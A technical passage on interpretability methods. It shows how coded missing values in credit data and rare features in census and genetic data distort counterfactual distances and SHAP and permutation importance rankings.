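Subtraction gives a difference of 1 both between 7 and 8 and between −7 and −8. The first change means one more month has passed since the missed payment, while the second turns an applicant with a clean record into one with no usable accounts.

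Treating the column as a number also puts the clean record, coded as −7, in the wrong place. If a linear model adds 0.01 to the score for each month since the last missed payment, an applicant with a clean record scores 0.07 less than one who missed a payment this month, and 0.90 less than one who missed a payment 83 months ago. A distance function that subtracts the values places a clean record closest to a payment missed this month, because 0 is the count nearest to −7. A counterfactual search could also stop at −3, which has no meaning.

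A decision tree handles the codes better because it can separate them from the counts with a split at −0.5. But any distance function used to explain the tree still has to account for the codes. When Kurzelewski and Radzikowski sorted the applicants into three groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups rows by numerical distance, one group contained many rows with special or missing values.

Deleting the codes is simple but loses information. *TIP* (2017) removed the rows with −9 because they contained nothing else. Such rows are identical, which probably explains most of the 588 duplicates in the data. A version on OpenML, a repository of datasets, turns all three codes into missing values, so an applicant with a clean record looks the same as one with no usable accounts. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) drops rows and features with missing data, then replaces each number with yes-or-no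 columns such as "at least 3" and "at least 5" instalment loans. This adds another distortion, because going from 3 loans to 4 changes no column, while going from 4 to 5 flips one.

A code can also be a favorable sign. Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, derived a rule that approves applicants with low card debt and no credit inquiry in the last two years. They note that the data appear to record the lack of recent inquiries as −8 in the column for months since the last inquiry. Read as a number, −8 would suggest that these applicants had applied for credit more recently than anyone else.

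### One column becomes four

Russell kept the codes and gave each its own column. One column holds the count, and three yes-or-no indicators record which code applies, if any:

| Recorded value | Months | Clean record (−7) | No usable trades (−8) | No bureau record (−9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

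A linear model trained on these columns learns one weight for the number of months and a separate weight for each code, so a clean record can raise the score regardless of the weight on months. This encoding expands the dataset from 23 columns to 56.

The extra columns give a counterfactual search new ways to go wrong. It could switch on all three indicators at once, or combine a clean record with a count of 12 months. Russell's constraints prevent this. Let d_num be 1 if the feature holds an ordinary count, and let d₇, d₈ and d₉ be the three indicators. L and U are the lowest and highest counts allowed, F is a fixed value within that range, and l and u are the amounts by which the count moves down or up from F:

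d_num + d₇ + d₈ + d₉ = 1

months = F − l + u

0 ≤ l ≤ (F − L) · d_num

0 ≤ u ≤ (U − F) · d_num

The first line allows only one state. If that state is a code, d_num is 0, so l and u must also be 0 and the months column stays at F. (The paper gives the limit on l as L − F, which is negative whenever F is above the minimum, so the sign must be a mistake.) These constraints still allow a mixture, such as 0.4 of a clean record and 0.6 of a count, so the program also requires every indicator to be exactly 0 or 1.

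The integer program then searches for the smallest weighted sum of changes that obeys these constraints and moves the score across the decision line. Wachter and colleagues handled race by fixing its value by hand and repeating the search for each value. Russell estimates that doing this for every combination of categories here would have taken about 4 million runs.

F also affects the distance assigned to a change. If the applicant has a count, F is that count, so moving to a code adds no distance for the months column. If the applicant has a code, F is the median count, so moving to the median adds only the distance for switching the indicator. Russell calculates the MAD from the counts alone and weights each code by its rarity, as he did with race.

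### A missing risk estimate and a contradictory record

The explanation for one rejected applicant was that the result would have been "good" if "ExternalRiskEstimate took value 72 rather than -9". The external risk estimate is a summary similar to a credit score, and −9 means that it is missing. Russell concludes that the missing estimate was the only thing wrong with the application, so the applicant would know exactly what to correct. If −9 had been treated as a very low score, the explanation would have been that the applicant needed to improve their credit.

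One missing entry could plausibly matter so much. When Kurzelewski and Radzikowski measured permutation importance in their own model, the external risk estimate scored 0.0857 and the next-highest feature scored 0.0094.

But the explanation doesn't show that the applicant's other entries were in order. If rows with −9 contain nothing but −9, as *TIP* found, this applicant had no credit record. Changing one entry would still be enough to alter the model's answer, but the result would be an applicant whose risk estimate is 72 and whose other 22 entries are blank. The method counts moving a missing value to the median as no change, so 72 may simply be the median, and a lower estimate might have been enough.

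Another rejected applicant had missed a payment one month earlier. The first explanation changes this to −7, which means a clean record, and raises the time since the last credit inquiry from 0 to 24 months. It leaves every other feature unchanged, including one that describes the worst missed payment of the last 12 months. A later explanation for the same person shows that this feature had the value 4. Hind and colleagues read values above 5 as no missed payments in that period, so 4 indicates a missed payment. The changed applicant therefore has one feature that indicates a clean record and another that indicates a missed payment in the past year. Russell's constraints keep each feature consistent with itself, but don't check whether different features contradict each other.

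### How many months is a change of code worth?

The program also needs a rule for comparing the distance from −7 to −8 with a change in months. An invented group of 100 applicants is enough to compare the main proposals. Fifty have a count of months, 46 have a clean record and 4 have no usable trades. The counts run from 0 to 83, and 83 is the highest value in Russell's published explanations. Their standard deviation is 20 months, their MAD is 10, and two applicants with counts differ by 20 months on average.

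The table compares a move from 3 to 15 months with a move from code −7 to code −8. The last column gives the number of months that would add the same distance as the change of code.

| Scale | 3 to 15 months | −7 to −8 | −7 to −8, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's weights | 1.2 | 7.6 | 76 |
| Gower's distance | 0.14 | 1 | 83 |
| Two standard deviations | 0.30 | 1 | 40 |
| Mean distance | 0.60 | 1.86 | 37 |
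| Percentiles | 0.18 | undefined | none |
| Paths through dense data | 0.10 | no route | none |
| Average response | separate scale | 0.75 | none |

Four scales give an answer, and the largest answer is more than twice the smallest. Russell's weights also depend on the direction of the change, because his method sets the weight by the code the applicant moves to. Moving from a clean record to no usable trades counts as 76 months, because only 4 people have the code for no usable trades, while the reverse move counts as 30 months.

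**Gower's distance** divides a numeric change by the feature's range and counts any change of category as 1. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues use these rules to search for counterfactuals in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2020), and treat ordered values such as education levels as evenly spaced. Their search can prove that the counterfactual it finds is at most a tiny amount farther away than the nearest one, but only for the distance function the analyst has chosen.

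Under the rule, a change of category counts as much as a move across the entire range of a number. One unusual applicant can widen that range. If someone had last missed a payment 166 months ago, the move from 3 to 15 months would count half as much, and a change of code would count as much as a move of 166 months.

van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, measured how strongly Gower's rule favours categories. In simulations with 500 rows, two random rows differed by an average of 0.33 on an evenly spread numeric feature and 0.09 on a very skewed one. A category with two equally common values gives an average of 0.5, and one with five gives 0.8. The category therefore contributes more to the total distance before anyone has asked whether it matters. With only 50 rows the skewed feature averaged 0.17, because a larger sample contains more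 extreme values and so has a wider range.

To compare regression coefficients, the statistician Andrew Gelman divides numeric inputs by twice their standard deviation and leaves yes-or-no inputs as 0 and 1. A yes-or-no feature that splits the data evenly has a standard deviation of 0.5, so switching it from 0 to 1 is a change of two standard deviations, the same as one unit of a rescaled numeric input. This equivalence fails for rare categories. Only 4 people in 100 have no usable trades, so that indicator has a standard deviation of about 0.2. Switching it on is a change of 5.1 standard deviations, but it counts the same as a numeric change of two. The result also depends on the coding, because a move between two codes changes two indicators, and adding both would double the 40 months to 80.

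Van de Velden and colleagues propose a **mean-distance** correction, which divides each feature's distances by the average distance between two random rows, so that every feature contributes equally on average. Two random applicants in the invented group are in different states (a count, −7 or −8) with probability 1 − (0.50² + 0.46² + 0.04²) = 0.537, so a change of state has a scaled distance of 1/0.537 = 1.86. A difference of 20 months has a scaled distance of 1.

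"Unbiased" here means that the type of a feature doesn't affect its average contribution. It doesn't mean that the price is independent of who is in the data. For a yes-or-no feature with prevalence p, two random people differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and a change costs the inverse of that:

price = 1 / (2p(1 − p))

Under a correction that makes features equal on average, changing a category adds 2 to the distance at a prevalence of 50% and 8.9 at 6%. In the law-school data, a change of race would therefore count 4.4 times as much at 6% as at 50%, compared with 2.1 times under Russell's rule. The correction makes it even harder for a counterfactual to change a rare category.

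That isn't a flaw in the tasks the method was designed for, such as grouping similar rows when nobody knows which features matter. Van de Velden and colleagues don't claim the method is optimal, and they say that analysts with a reason to weight a feature differently should do so. They also found, in data on 408 football players, that features with equal average distances still had unequal effects on a two-dimensional map of the players.

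Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Models*, use rarity more directly. They place categories on a scale from 0 to 1, with the most common at 0 and rarer ones closer to 1. For example, categories with 11, 6 and 1 members get the values 0, 0.5 and 1. Two occupations with the same number of workers get the same value, however different the work, so a change from one to the other counts as zero.

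**Percentiles** measure a change by the share of people it passes. Ustun and colleagues, who developed an integer program for linear models at the same time as Russell, measure changes this way. If 7 of the 100 invented applicants have counts of 3 months or less and 25 have counts of 15 or less, moving from 3 to 15 passes 18 people. Moving from 60 to 72, which is also 12 months, might pass only one. Percentiles suit an applicant who wants to know how unusual a change would be, but a change that passes 18 people counts as the same size in every feature.

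Codes have no percentiles because they have no meaningful order, but software will still calculate percentiles if it reads the codes as numbers. Four people are at −8 or below and 50 are at −7 or below, so a move between −8 and −7 appears to pass 46 people. If FICO had swapped the two labels, the same move would appear to pass 4. Russell notes that Ustun and colleagues did not consider features that mix counts and codes.

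**Paths through dense data** replace the straight line between two applicants with a route through other applicants. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) connects each row to others within a chosen distance. Each link's weight is its length multiplied by a factor that is larger where data are sparse. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight to a row with the desired outcome. The endpoint is a real row, so this method wouldn't produce the contradictory payment record described above.

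The method still needs another distance function to measure the links. With Gower's distance and a maximum link of 0.2, an applicant can go from 3 to 15 months in one step of 0.14. If the factor at the midpoint, 9 months, is 0.69, the step's weighted length is 0.10. Changing the code from −7 to −8 has a length of 1, which exceeds the maximum, and the change can't be split into smaller steps. Raising the maximum to 1 would allow this change, but would also let the applicant cross the whole range of months in one step. Poyiadzi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only continuous features, although the program also runs with discrete ones.

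### Measuring a change by its effect

A lender might reasonably call two categories similar if their members repay equally often. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, build a distance on this idea. They work at the bank Wells Fargo and want to check that small changes in the inputs don't move a model's predictions too much. The distance between categories a and b is

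d(a, b) = |average outcome in a − average outcome in b|

divided by the largest such difference within the feature. Suppose that 60% of the invented applicants with counts turn out "bad", along with 40% of those with clean records and 55% of those with no usable trades. The largest difference is 20 points and the change from −7 to −8 is 15 points, so its size is 0.75.

Dividing by the largest difference gives odd results in their own example, which uses credit-card data from Taiwan. The default rate was 23.5% for cardholders with a university education and 25.6% for those with a high-school education. This gap of 2.1 points has a size of 0.12, because a small "others" group defaulted far less often, which makes the largest difference much bigger. The default rate was 23.5% for married people and 21.2% for single people. This gap of 2.3 points has a size of 0.97, because no marital-status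 category has a default rate far from the rest.

The two values of any binary feature are a distance of 1 apart, however small the difference in outcomes. The main test varies sex, education and marital status together and allows a total distance of 0.6, which is 20% of the maximum of 3. It therefore never changes anyone's sex or changes anyone from married to single. Prakash R and colleagues defend treating a change of sex as more than a local perturbation, but a model could therefore depend heavily on sex and still pass the test.

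The method doesn't put numbers on the same scale either. Numeric features have a separate limit, expressed as a percentage of their standard deviation, and in the combined tests the limit for categories is five times as high. That ratio affects which model appears most stable, because a boosted-tree model was the least stable of the three tested under small changes to numeric features alone but the most stable under changes to categories alone.

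A more basic objection to using outcomes this way is that the size of a change is then itself a difference in outcomes, so dividing the change in the output by that size cancels the effect. Before any rescaling, a change from −7 to −8 has a size of 0.15, and an accurate model's prediction also changes by about 0.15. A change from a count to −7 has a size of 0.20 and moves the prediction by about 0.20. The ratio is about 1 in both cases, and would be about 1 even for a category that hardly affected repayment. A ranking built on these ratios therefore can't show which change matters most.

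The problem is worse when the unit comes from the model under examination instead of from recorded outcomes. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, weight each squared difference by the size of the feature's SHAP value:

d(x, x′)² = Σ |SHAPⱼ| · (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²

For example, the applicant in the first section's loan score had no home (SHAP value −0.5) and no bankruptcy (SHAP value 0.06). Buying a home would therefore have a squared distance of 0.5 and going bankrupt one of 0.06, although bankruptcy would change the score by three times as much.

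A bank can use outcomes to measure the size of a change if it only wants to know whether its model's predictions jump between groups with similar repayment records. But an examiner who wants to know whether race affects a decision needs a measure that doesn't depend on outcomes.

Van de Velden and colleagues describe a family of distances between categories that ignores the outcome and compares how the other categorical features are distributed within each category. If 80% of applicants with clean records own several credit cards but only 10% of those with no usable trades do, the two codes differ by 0.7 on that feature. The analyst averages such differences over the other categorical features. This would separate −7 from −8 without using repayment data, but the distance between two categories is zero when their feature is independent of all the others. In a dataset where men and women had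 the same jobs, housing and credit histories, changing sex would therefore add nothing to the distance.

### Dividing the change after the search

Lu and Borgonovo (2025), in *Combining Counterfactuals and Sensitivity Analysis*, propose measuring how much each change in a counterfactual contributed by dividing the difference between the original and counterfactual predictions among the features that changed. They object to the common practice of counting how often a feature changes across counterfactuals, because a feature can change often and have little effect. A count also doesn't show the direction of the effect or any interaction with other features.

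With two changed features, the division takes four runs of the model. Take the applicant whose explanation required a clean record and 24 months since the last inquiry, and suppose that some model gives these chances of a "good" result:

| Missed payment | Last inquiry | Chance of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month ago | 0 months ago | 40% |
| none on record | 0 months ago | 47% |
| 1 month ago | 24 months ago | 45% |
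| none on record | 24 months ago | 55% |

The clean record adds 7 points by itself and the inquiry adds 5. Together they add 15, so the remaining 3 points come from their interaction. Comparing these contributions doesn't require converting between months and codes, because they are all in percentage points of the prediction.

The middle rows of the table may not describe possible applicants, and the model's output for an impossible applicant is an extrapolation. Lu and Borgonovo therefore combine the search with a step that identifies impossible points. The final row also needs checking here, because it combines a clean record with a missed payment in the past year.

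The distance function still determines which changes there are to divide. Another explanation for the same applicant uses no codes and only raises the average age of the accounts from 78 months to 298. A scale that assigned codes a greater distance might have ranked this explanation first, and the clean record would then have had no share.

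## Census income: rare values in importance rankings

The Adult dataset, from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, mixes numbers and categories more simply than the credit files do. Each row describes a person in the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. YData's *census report*, a statistical profile of the data, covers 32,561 people, and the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset* gives the share earning above $50,000 as about 24%. The features include age, years of education, weekly working hours, marital status, occupation, race and sex. Two more columns record capital gains and losses from selling assets such as shares.

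Few people in the data have a capital gain or loss, but having one can change a person's prediction a great deal. Whether such a feature ranks above one that affects everybody slightly depends on how the analyst combines the effects across people.

### Pricing a change of marital status

Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues (2019), in *EMAP*, looked for the smallest change to a person's features that would reverse a model's prediction. Their black box was a random forest. Instead of running a new search for every person, they trained two neural networks. One imitates the forest, with an accuracy of 88%, and supplies the derivatives that a forest lacks. The other takes a person's features and returns a changed version. Its training rewards changes that reverse the imitation's prediction and penalises large ones:

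penalty = λ · (length of the numeric change) + η · (number of categories changed)

Chapman-Rounds and colleagues rescaled the numeric features to a standard deviation of 1, then set λ to 0.1 and η to 2.0. A change of category is therefore penalized as much as a numeric change of 20 standard deviations. The standard deviation of age is about 13.6 years in the full data, so a change in marital status is penalized as much as a change in age of about 273 years.

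One example from Chapman-Rounds and colleagues is a married executive, aged 41, who works 60 hours a week and has a predicted income above $50,000. The changed version is a 34.8-year-old widower who works 40 hours a week in farming or fishing. They leave open whether the six-year difference in age or the move from married to widowed is the more substantial change. However, their penalty treats the change in marital status as much larger, since it adds 2.0 to the penalty and the age difference adds about 0.05.

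They needed the high penalty because the network otherwise changed the categories so much that its explanations were uninformative. That is a sensible reason for choosing a setting, but it doesn't measure how large a change in marital status is. They also suggest measuring how far apart two categories are in a learned embedding, which represents each category as a list of numbers.

Two years later, *FIMAP*, by Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, kept both penalties and added another for changing more than one category per person. Its new examples include a Black man aged 36 with a predicted income below $50,000. The network changes his race to white, makes him 4.5 years older and adds 2.7 working hours, and the prediction rises above $50,000. This raises the question of whether the change of age or of race is more substantial. The paper concludes that the change of race was enough to reverse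 the prediction, but the example doesn't test that change alone. The changes to age and hours added only about 0.04 to the penalty, so there was little pressure on the network to leave them out. Running the forest on the same man with only his race changed would have shown whether race was enough.

Another example changes the person's sex from female to male and removes four years of education, yet the prediction rises. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues suspect that correlations between the features explain this. The penalty for numeric changes may also contribute, because it is only about 0.16 for a change that doesn't help.

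### Two columns of zeros

Before training, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues deleted six columns as uninformative or highly skewed, including capital gain and capital loss. YData's profile shows how skewed those two are:

| | Capital gain | Capital loss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with zero | 91.7% | 95.3% |
| 95th percentile | 5,013 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 7,385 | 403 |
| Median absolute deviation | 0 | 0 |
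| Maximum | 99,999 | 4,356 |

The maximum capital gain, 99,999, is probably a cap or a code, because 159 people have that value and the next-highest is 41,310.

Neither the MAD nor the standard deviation is a suitable unit for capital gain. The MAD is zero, as it was for race in the law-school data, so any gain would be infinitely far from none. The standard deviation makes large changes count for too little. A move from 0 to 99,999 is 13.5 standard deviations, which would carry a penalty of 1.35 under the scheme in *EMAP*. The network could have given someone the largest gain in the data for a smaller penalty than changing their occupation.

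Deleting the columns avoids both problems, but only someone who trains the model can do this. An analyst explaining an existing model that uses capital gains needs a way to rank their importance.

### One set of SHAP values, four rankings

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, kept both columns. They trained a model on the Adult data, calculated SHAP values for every person in the training set, and then summarised each feature's values in four ways:

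- mean absolute value: the average size of the SHAP values, ignoring their signs
- range: the highest SHAP value minus the lowest
- typical range: the 95th percentile minus the 5th
- frequency in the top three: the share of people for whom the feature has one of the three largest SHAP values, ignoring signs

By default, SHAP's software ranks features by their mean absolute SHAP value. Capital loss ranks eighth by that measure but second by range, because a few people have unusually large losses. Capital gain ranks third by the mean, at 0.73, but is among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week has a lower mean, 0.43, but is among the top three for 34%.

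The SHAP documentation contains similar reversals. In a model of the Adult data on the *scatter plot* page, age ranks first by mean absolute SHAP value, but capital gain ranks first by maximum and by 95th percentile. *Census income classification with XGBoost* describes the same contrast in another model, where capital gain moves a few predictions a lot, while age moves all of them by a smaller amount. In a third model, from *Census income classification with scikit-learn*, marital status has the highest average importance, but capital gain can matter more for a particular person.

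The XGBoost page also compares three of XGBoost's built-in importance measures, finds that they contradict each other, and recommends SHAP, claiming that its consistency guarantee means it will order the features correctly. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) defines consistency more narrowly, as a guarantee that a feature's SHAP value won't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Because this compares the same feature in two models, it doesn't determine which of two features in one model should rank higher when thousands of people's SHAP values are combined into one number per feature.

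### How rarity enters each score

A yes-or-no feature is enough to show where the disagreement comes from. Suppose the model adds b to its output when x = 1 and nothing when x = 0, that a share p of people have x = 1, and that x is independent of the other features. As with the loan score, SHAP with random draws gives each person

φ = b(x − p)

People with the feature get b(1 − p), and people without it get −bp. From these two values the scores follow:

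range = |b|

mean absolute SHAP value = p · |b|(1 − p) + (1 − p) · |b|p = 2p(1 − p)|b|

contribution to the output's variance = p(1 − p)b²

permutation importance under squared error = 2p(1 − p)b²

Permutation importance is again twice the variance if the model's remaining errors are pure noise. Shuffling gives a person the other value with probability 2p(1 − p), and each such change adds b² to the squared error on average.

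Prevalence enters the SHAP formulas because, as *VARSHAP* (2025) points out, SHAP typically draws a missing feature's values from the whole dataset.

Now compare a common feature with a small effect (p = 0.5, b = 1) and a rare feature with a large one (p = 0.01, b = 10):

| Score | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 10 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.5 | 0.198 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.99 |
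| Permutation importance, squared error | 0.5 | 1.98 |
| Typical range | 1 | 0 |
| Share of people for whom it is the larger of the two | 99% | 1% |

The rare feature ranks higher by range, variance and permutation importance, but lower by the mean and the share of people. It shows no importance when measured by typical range.

The scores differ in how much a feature's effect must grow to offset its rarity. If a rare feature becomes four times rarer, its effect has to be four times as large to keep the same mean absolute SHAP value, but only twice as large to keep the same variance or permutation importance. The range doesn't depend on rarity. With an effect of 10, the rare feature ranks above the common one by variance at any prevalence above about 0.25%, but by mean absolute SHAP value only above about 2.6%, so the two rankings disagree between those prevalences.

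SHAP and permutation importance rank the features differently here because SHAP averages absolute values while permutation importance averages squared errors. If the model fits perfectly and the analyst measures absolute error instead, permutation importance is also 2p(1 − p)|b|, and the common feature ranks first again. Squaring makes one error of 10 count as much as a hundred errors of 1. Whether that is right depends on the consequences of errors in practice.

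A developer who simplifies a model by deleting the features with the lowest mean absolute SHAP values would delete the rare feature first. Retraining without it would raise the mean squared error by 0.99, about four times as much as deleting the common feature would. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) calls the use of mean absolute SHAP values for global importance a heuristic. It proposes SAGE, which divides the model's accuracy, rather than its predictions, among the features. Under squared error, the SAGE values for the two invented features would equal the variances, 0.99 and 0.25, so the rare feature would rank first.

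The ranking can also change with the rows the analyst explains, even if the model stays the same. If 3% of people in the sample have the rare feature instead of 1%, its mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0.198 to 0.58 and overtakes the common feature's. Such samples are not unusual. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues discarded rows until there were as many high earners as low earners, which changes the prevalence of any feature that is more common in one group than in the other.

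### Capital gain among people who have none

These formulas also help explain the capital gain result. Only 8.3% of people in the data have a capital gain, yet Okeson and colleagues found it among the top three features for 20% of people. If their training data had the same share of people with gains, more than half of that 20% must have had none.

Treating capital gain as a yes-or-no feature shows roughly how this happens. At a prevalence of 8.3%, a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.73 implies an effect of about 4.8. People with a gain would get a SHAP value of about 4.4, and everyone else would get about −0.4. The average size for hours worked is 0.43, so for some people the value for having no gain could easily be among the three largest. People who lack a yes-or-no feature always account for exactly half of its mean absolute SHAP value, however rare the feature is.

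An effect of 4.8 would be very large. SHAP's documentation gives the outputs of a similar census model in log-odds, and adding 4.8 on that scale multiplies the odds of a high income by about 120.

The same arithmetic could hide discrimination in a ranking. The data contain 311 people in the category "Amer-Indian-Eskimo", about 1% of the total. Suppose the category had its own yes-or-no column and a model subtracted 4.8 from the score of everyone in the group. The column's mean absolute SHAP value would be about 0.09, roughly a fifth of the value for hours worked. Okeson and colleagues warn more generally that averages can obscure harmful behaviour towards a particular group of people.

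### What developers did with four rankings

In the summer of 2020, Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers who worked in fields such as medicine, finance and retail. Nine had used SHAP. The interviews were about interpretability tools in general, but all ten developers used rankings by mean absolute value somewhere in their work. They used the rankings to get an overall sense of a model, check that the top features were plausible, choose features for closer study, and explain the model to colleagues. Some mentioned that the mean fails to account for rare features with a large influence, and one called such rankings "somewhat arbitrary".

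Seven of the ten returned for a second interview of about an hour. Four saw the census model, and the three who worked most with medical data saw a model that uses data from NHANES, a US health survey, to predict the risk of death. Everyone first saw the standard ranking and plots of the individual SHAP values, then described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-specialist, and how they would start debugging it. They then saw all four rankings, with a short note on the possible uses of each, and answered the same questions again.

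With only the standard ranking, most participants explained the model using the top three to five features. The extra rankings made them less certain. One said the exercise had "broadened my confidence intervals" on the importance of each feature, and another didn't know which ranking to trust. Three participants looked for features that ranked highly everywhere. Five looked for disagreements and tried to find the cause, which led to some useful discoveries. One participant with the medical data looked into blood pressure because it often ranked in the top three, and found a group of patients with diastolic readings below 20. Such readings are unrealistic and probably indicate missing or mistyped values.

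A participant working with the census data first listed capital gain as influential, then noticed that its rank varied and thought outliers had raised its mean importance. This was a good reason to inspect the column, but outliers are probably only part of the explanation, since people without a gain may account for about half of that mean.

The study gives good evidence that seeing several rankings makes experienced developers more cautious and gives them ideas about what to check. The evidence that they understand the model better is weaker, because Okeson and colleagues recorded what participants said but didn't score their answers against the model's behaviour. Everyone also saw the standard ranking first, so some of the change may have come from looking at the same model twice. Most participants had not used the information about rare effects that was already in the first-round plots.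 Several doubted that they would have time to compare four rankings in their normal work.

The standard practice still seems to be in use. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) observes that scientists tend to get global scores by simply aggregating local ones. *φ-Table* (2025) reports that the common format is still a ranking by size that omits the direction and uncertainty of the effects.

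### Sweeping from the minimum to the maximum

Some methods ignore how common each value is. In *Opening Black Box Data Mining Models Using Sensitivity Analysis*, Cortez and Embrechts describe a one-factor-at-a-time sweep that moves a feature through evenly spaced levels, usually six, from its minimum in the data to its maximum. The analyst records the output at each level and calculates the outputs' range, their variance, or the average size of the steps between them. For an unordered categorical feature, the sweep covers all the values or a random selection.

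The sweep weights each level equally, however many people are near it. A yes-or-no feature has only the levels 0 and 1, so p does not affect the result. The sweep gives the invented rare feature a range of 10 and a variance of 50, compared with 1 and 0.5 for the common feature.

In the census data, a six-level sweep of capital gain would test roughly 0, 20,000, 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 99,999. Nearly all the people in the data have gains at or near 0, and only 253 (0.8%) have gains of 20,000 or more, yet five of the six levels are in that range. Nobody has a gain between 41,310 and 99,999, so the model's output at 60,000 and 80,000 is an extrapolation.

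Cortez and Embrechts also offer a sweep through evenly spaced quantiles, which follows the distribution of the data more closely. With six levels, the quantiles are the minimum, the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles, and the maximum. For capital gain, the first five are all 0. The procedure deletes repeated values, so the sweep compares only 0 and 99,999, and the rarest values again count as much as the most common one. Keeping the repeats and averaging over them would preserve some information about how common each value is.

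Their synthetic tests couldn't have revealed this problem. They drew every input from the same normal distribution, so none had a large group of zeros and a few extreme values. In those tests, the range and the average step came close to the true influence of the inputs, while the variance exaggerated the influence of the strongest input.

A sweep is still useful for finding how far a feature could move the output. To show how often that happens, Cortez and Embrechts suggest drawing a histogram of the feature's values with the curve of its effects. For capital gain, the histogram would have one tall bar at zero and almost nothing under the rest of the curve.

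### Trimming, splitting and reporting two numbers

Okeson and colleagues introduced the typical range because a single extreme person can determine the full range. In the medical data, white and red blood cell counts both had a large full range, but only white blood cell count still ranked highly after trimming to the typical range. This suggests that red blood cell count matters a lot for only a few patients.

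But trimming the top and bottom 5% also removes real effects on small groups. In an additive model, a yes-or-no feature that fewer than 5% of people have gets a typical range of exactly zero, however large its effect. Capital loss, which 4.7% of people have, is just below that limit, while capital gain, at 8.3%, is above it. A cut at the 90th percentile could also remove the effect of having a gain. The invented penalty on 311 people would disappear under either cut. Okeson and colleagues acknowledge that the 5% limit is somewhat arbitrary. The limit should be well below the size of any group that the analyst needs to protect.

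Showing several rankings keeps rare effects visible, but leaves the reader to decide which ranking matters. It also lets a company choose which ranking to publish. A lender whose model penalises a small group could publish only the mean absolute values, which would be correct but could hide the penalty.

Plotting every person's SHAP value avoids having to choose how to summarize them. SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page demonstrates the standard version, which draws one dot per person in a row for each feature, so a rare but large effect appears as a thin tail of dots. Lundberg and colleagues used sets of individual explanations to find risk factors for death that are rare in the US population but have a large effect. Such plots work for a dozen features, but Okeson and colleagues consider them too burdensome to compare when a model has hundreds. By default, the software also orders the rows by mean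 absolute value and shows only ten features, so the plot can leave out a feature whose effect is rare but large.

Another option is to split the people into groups and rank the features within each. SHAP's *bar plot* page uses a decision tree to find the two groups whose SHAP values differ most. In the census data, this separates people with low capital gains from those with high ones, and the analyst doesn't need to know in advance that capital gain is unusual. However, such a tree normally chooses its split by squared differences, so it separates a rare group only if the effect is large enough to make up for the group's small size. With only two groups, any other small group remains part of a larger one.

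The right summary also depends on what the ranking is for. *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a volume of symposium proceedings, describes work for factory engineers who want to predict faulty products from test measurements. Predictable faults are rare, so a measurement that matters for only a few predictions may be what the engineers need, and averaging importance over all predictions could hide it. That measurement is less useful to someone who wants to know what drives most predictions.

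Reporting prevalence and effect separately would suit both readers. For capital gain, the entry would be roughly "8.3% of people; effect 4.8". A reader could use these two numbers to calculate the mean absolute value, variance or range of a yes-or-no feature, and would see why the rankings differ. An effect estimated from few people also needs a margin of error, since the model had few examples to learn it from.

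For a numeric feature, even two numbers don't show how the effect varies with the feature's value. The 8.3% includes people with gains of 114 and 99,999, and a single effect averages over all of them. Dividing the gains into bands would show how the effect differs by size of gain, but the top band would contain 159 people with the same recorded value, and the analyst would still have to find out whether that value is an amount of money or a code.

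## Genetic studies: how common a variant is and how important it looks

Geneticists search hundreds or thousands of features for the few related to a disease, and an importance ranking can put useless features at the top. Many geneticists use random forests, which offer two importance scores. One is higher for common genetic variants than for rare ones, even when no variant has any effect.

### A variant as a feature

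The variants in these studies are mostly single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), single positions in the DNA where people differ. A SNP usually has two versions, called alleles, and the less common one is the minor allele. Each person inherits one allele from each parent, so the feature's value is the number of minor alleles they carry, which is 0, 1 or 2.

The minor-allele frequency, q, is the share of all copies in the population that are the minor allele. If the two copies a person inherits are independent, the three values occur in the proportions (1 − q)², 2q(1 − q) and q²:

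| Minor-allele frequency | No copies | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 40% | 36% | 48% | 16% |

In a study of 500 people, about 49 would carry the rarer variant, and only about one of them would have two copies. About 320 would carry the more common variant.

### Two scores from one forest

A random forest combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. For each tree, the software draws people at random from the data, with replacement, until it has as many draws as there are people. About 63% of the people are drawn at least once. The others are "out-of-bag", meaning that the software doesn't use them to train that tree.

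The tree starts with everyone in the draw in one group, called a node, and splits it in two, for instance into people with and without a copy of some minor allele. It then splits the new nodes, and continues until they are small. At each node the software picks a few features at random, tries every possible split on them, and keeps the split that best separates the outcomes. The usual measure is Gini impurity:

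G = 1 − Σ p_c²

where p_c is the share of people in the node with outcome c. A node with 50 patients and 50 healthy people has an impurity of 0.5. If a split produces one node with 40 patients and 10 healthy people and another with the reverse, each has an impurity of 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, so the gain is 0.18.

Gini importance adds up the gains from all the splits on a feature, weighting each by the number of people in the node, and averages the total over the trees. It measures how well the feature separated the people used to train each tree. Permutation importance works as in the first section, except that the software shuffles the feature only among each tree's out-of-bag people, so it measures how much the feature helps predictions for people who weren't used to train that tree.

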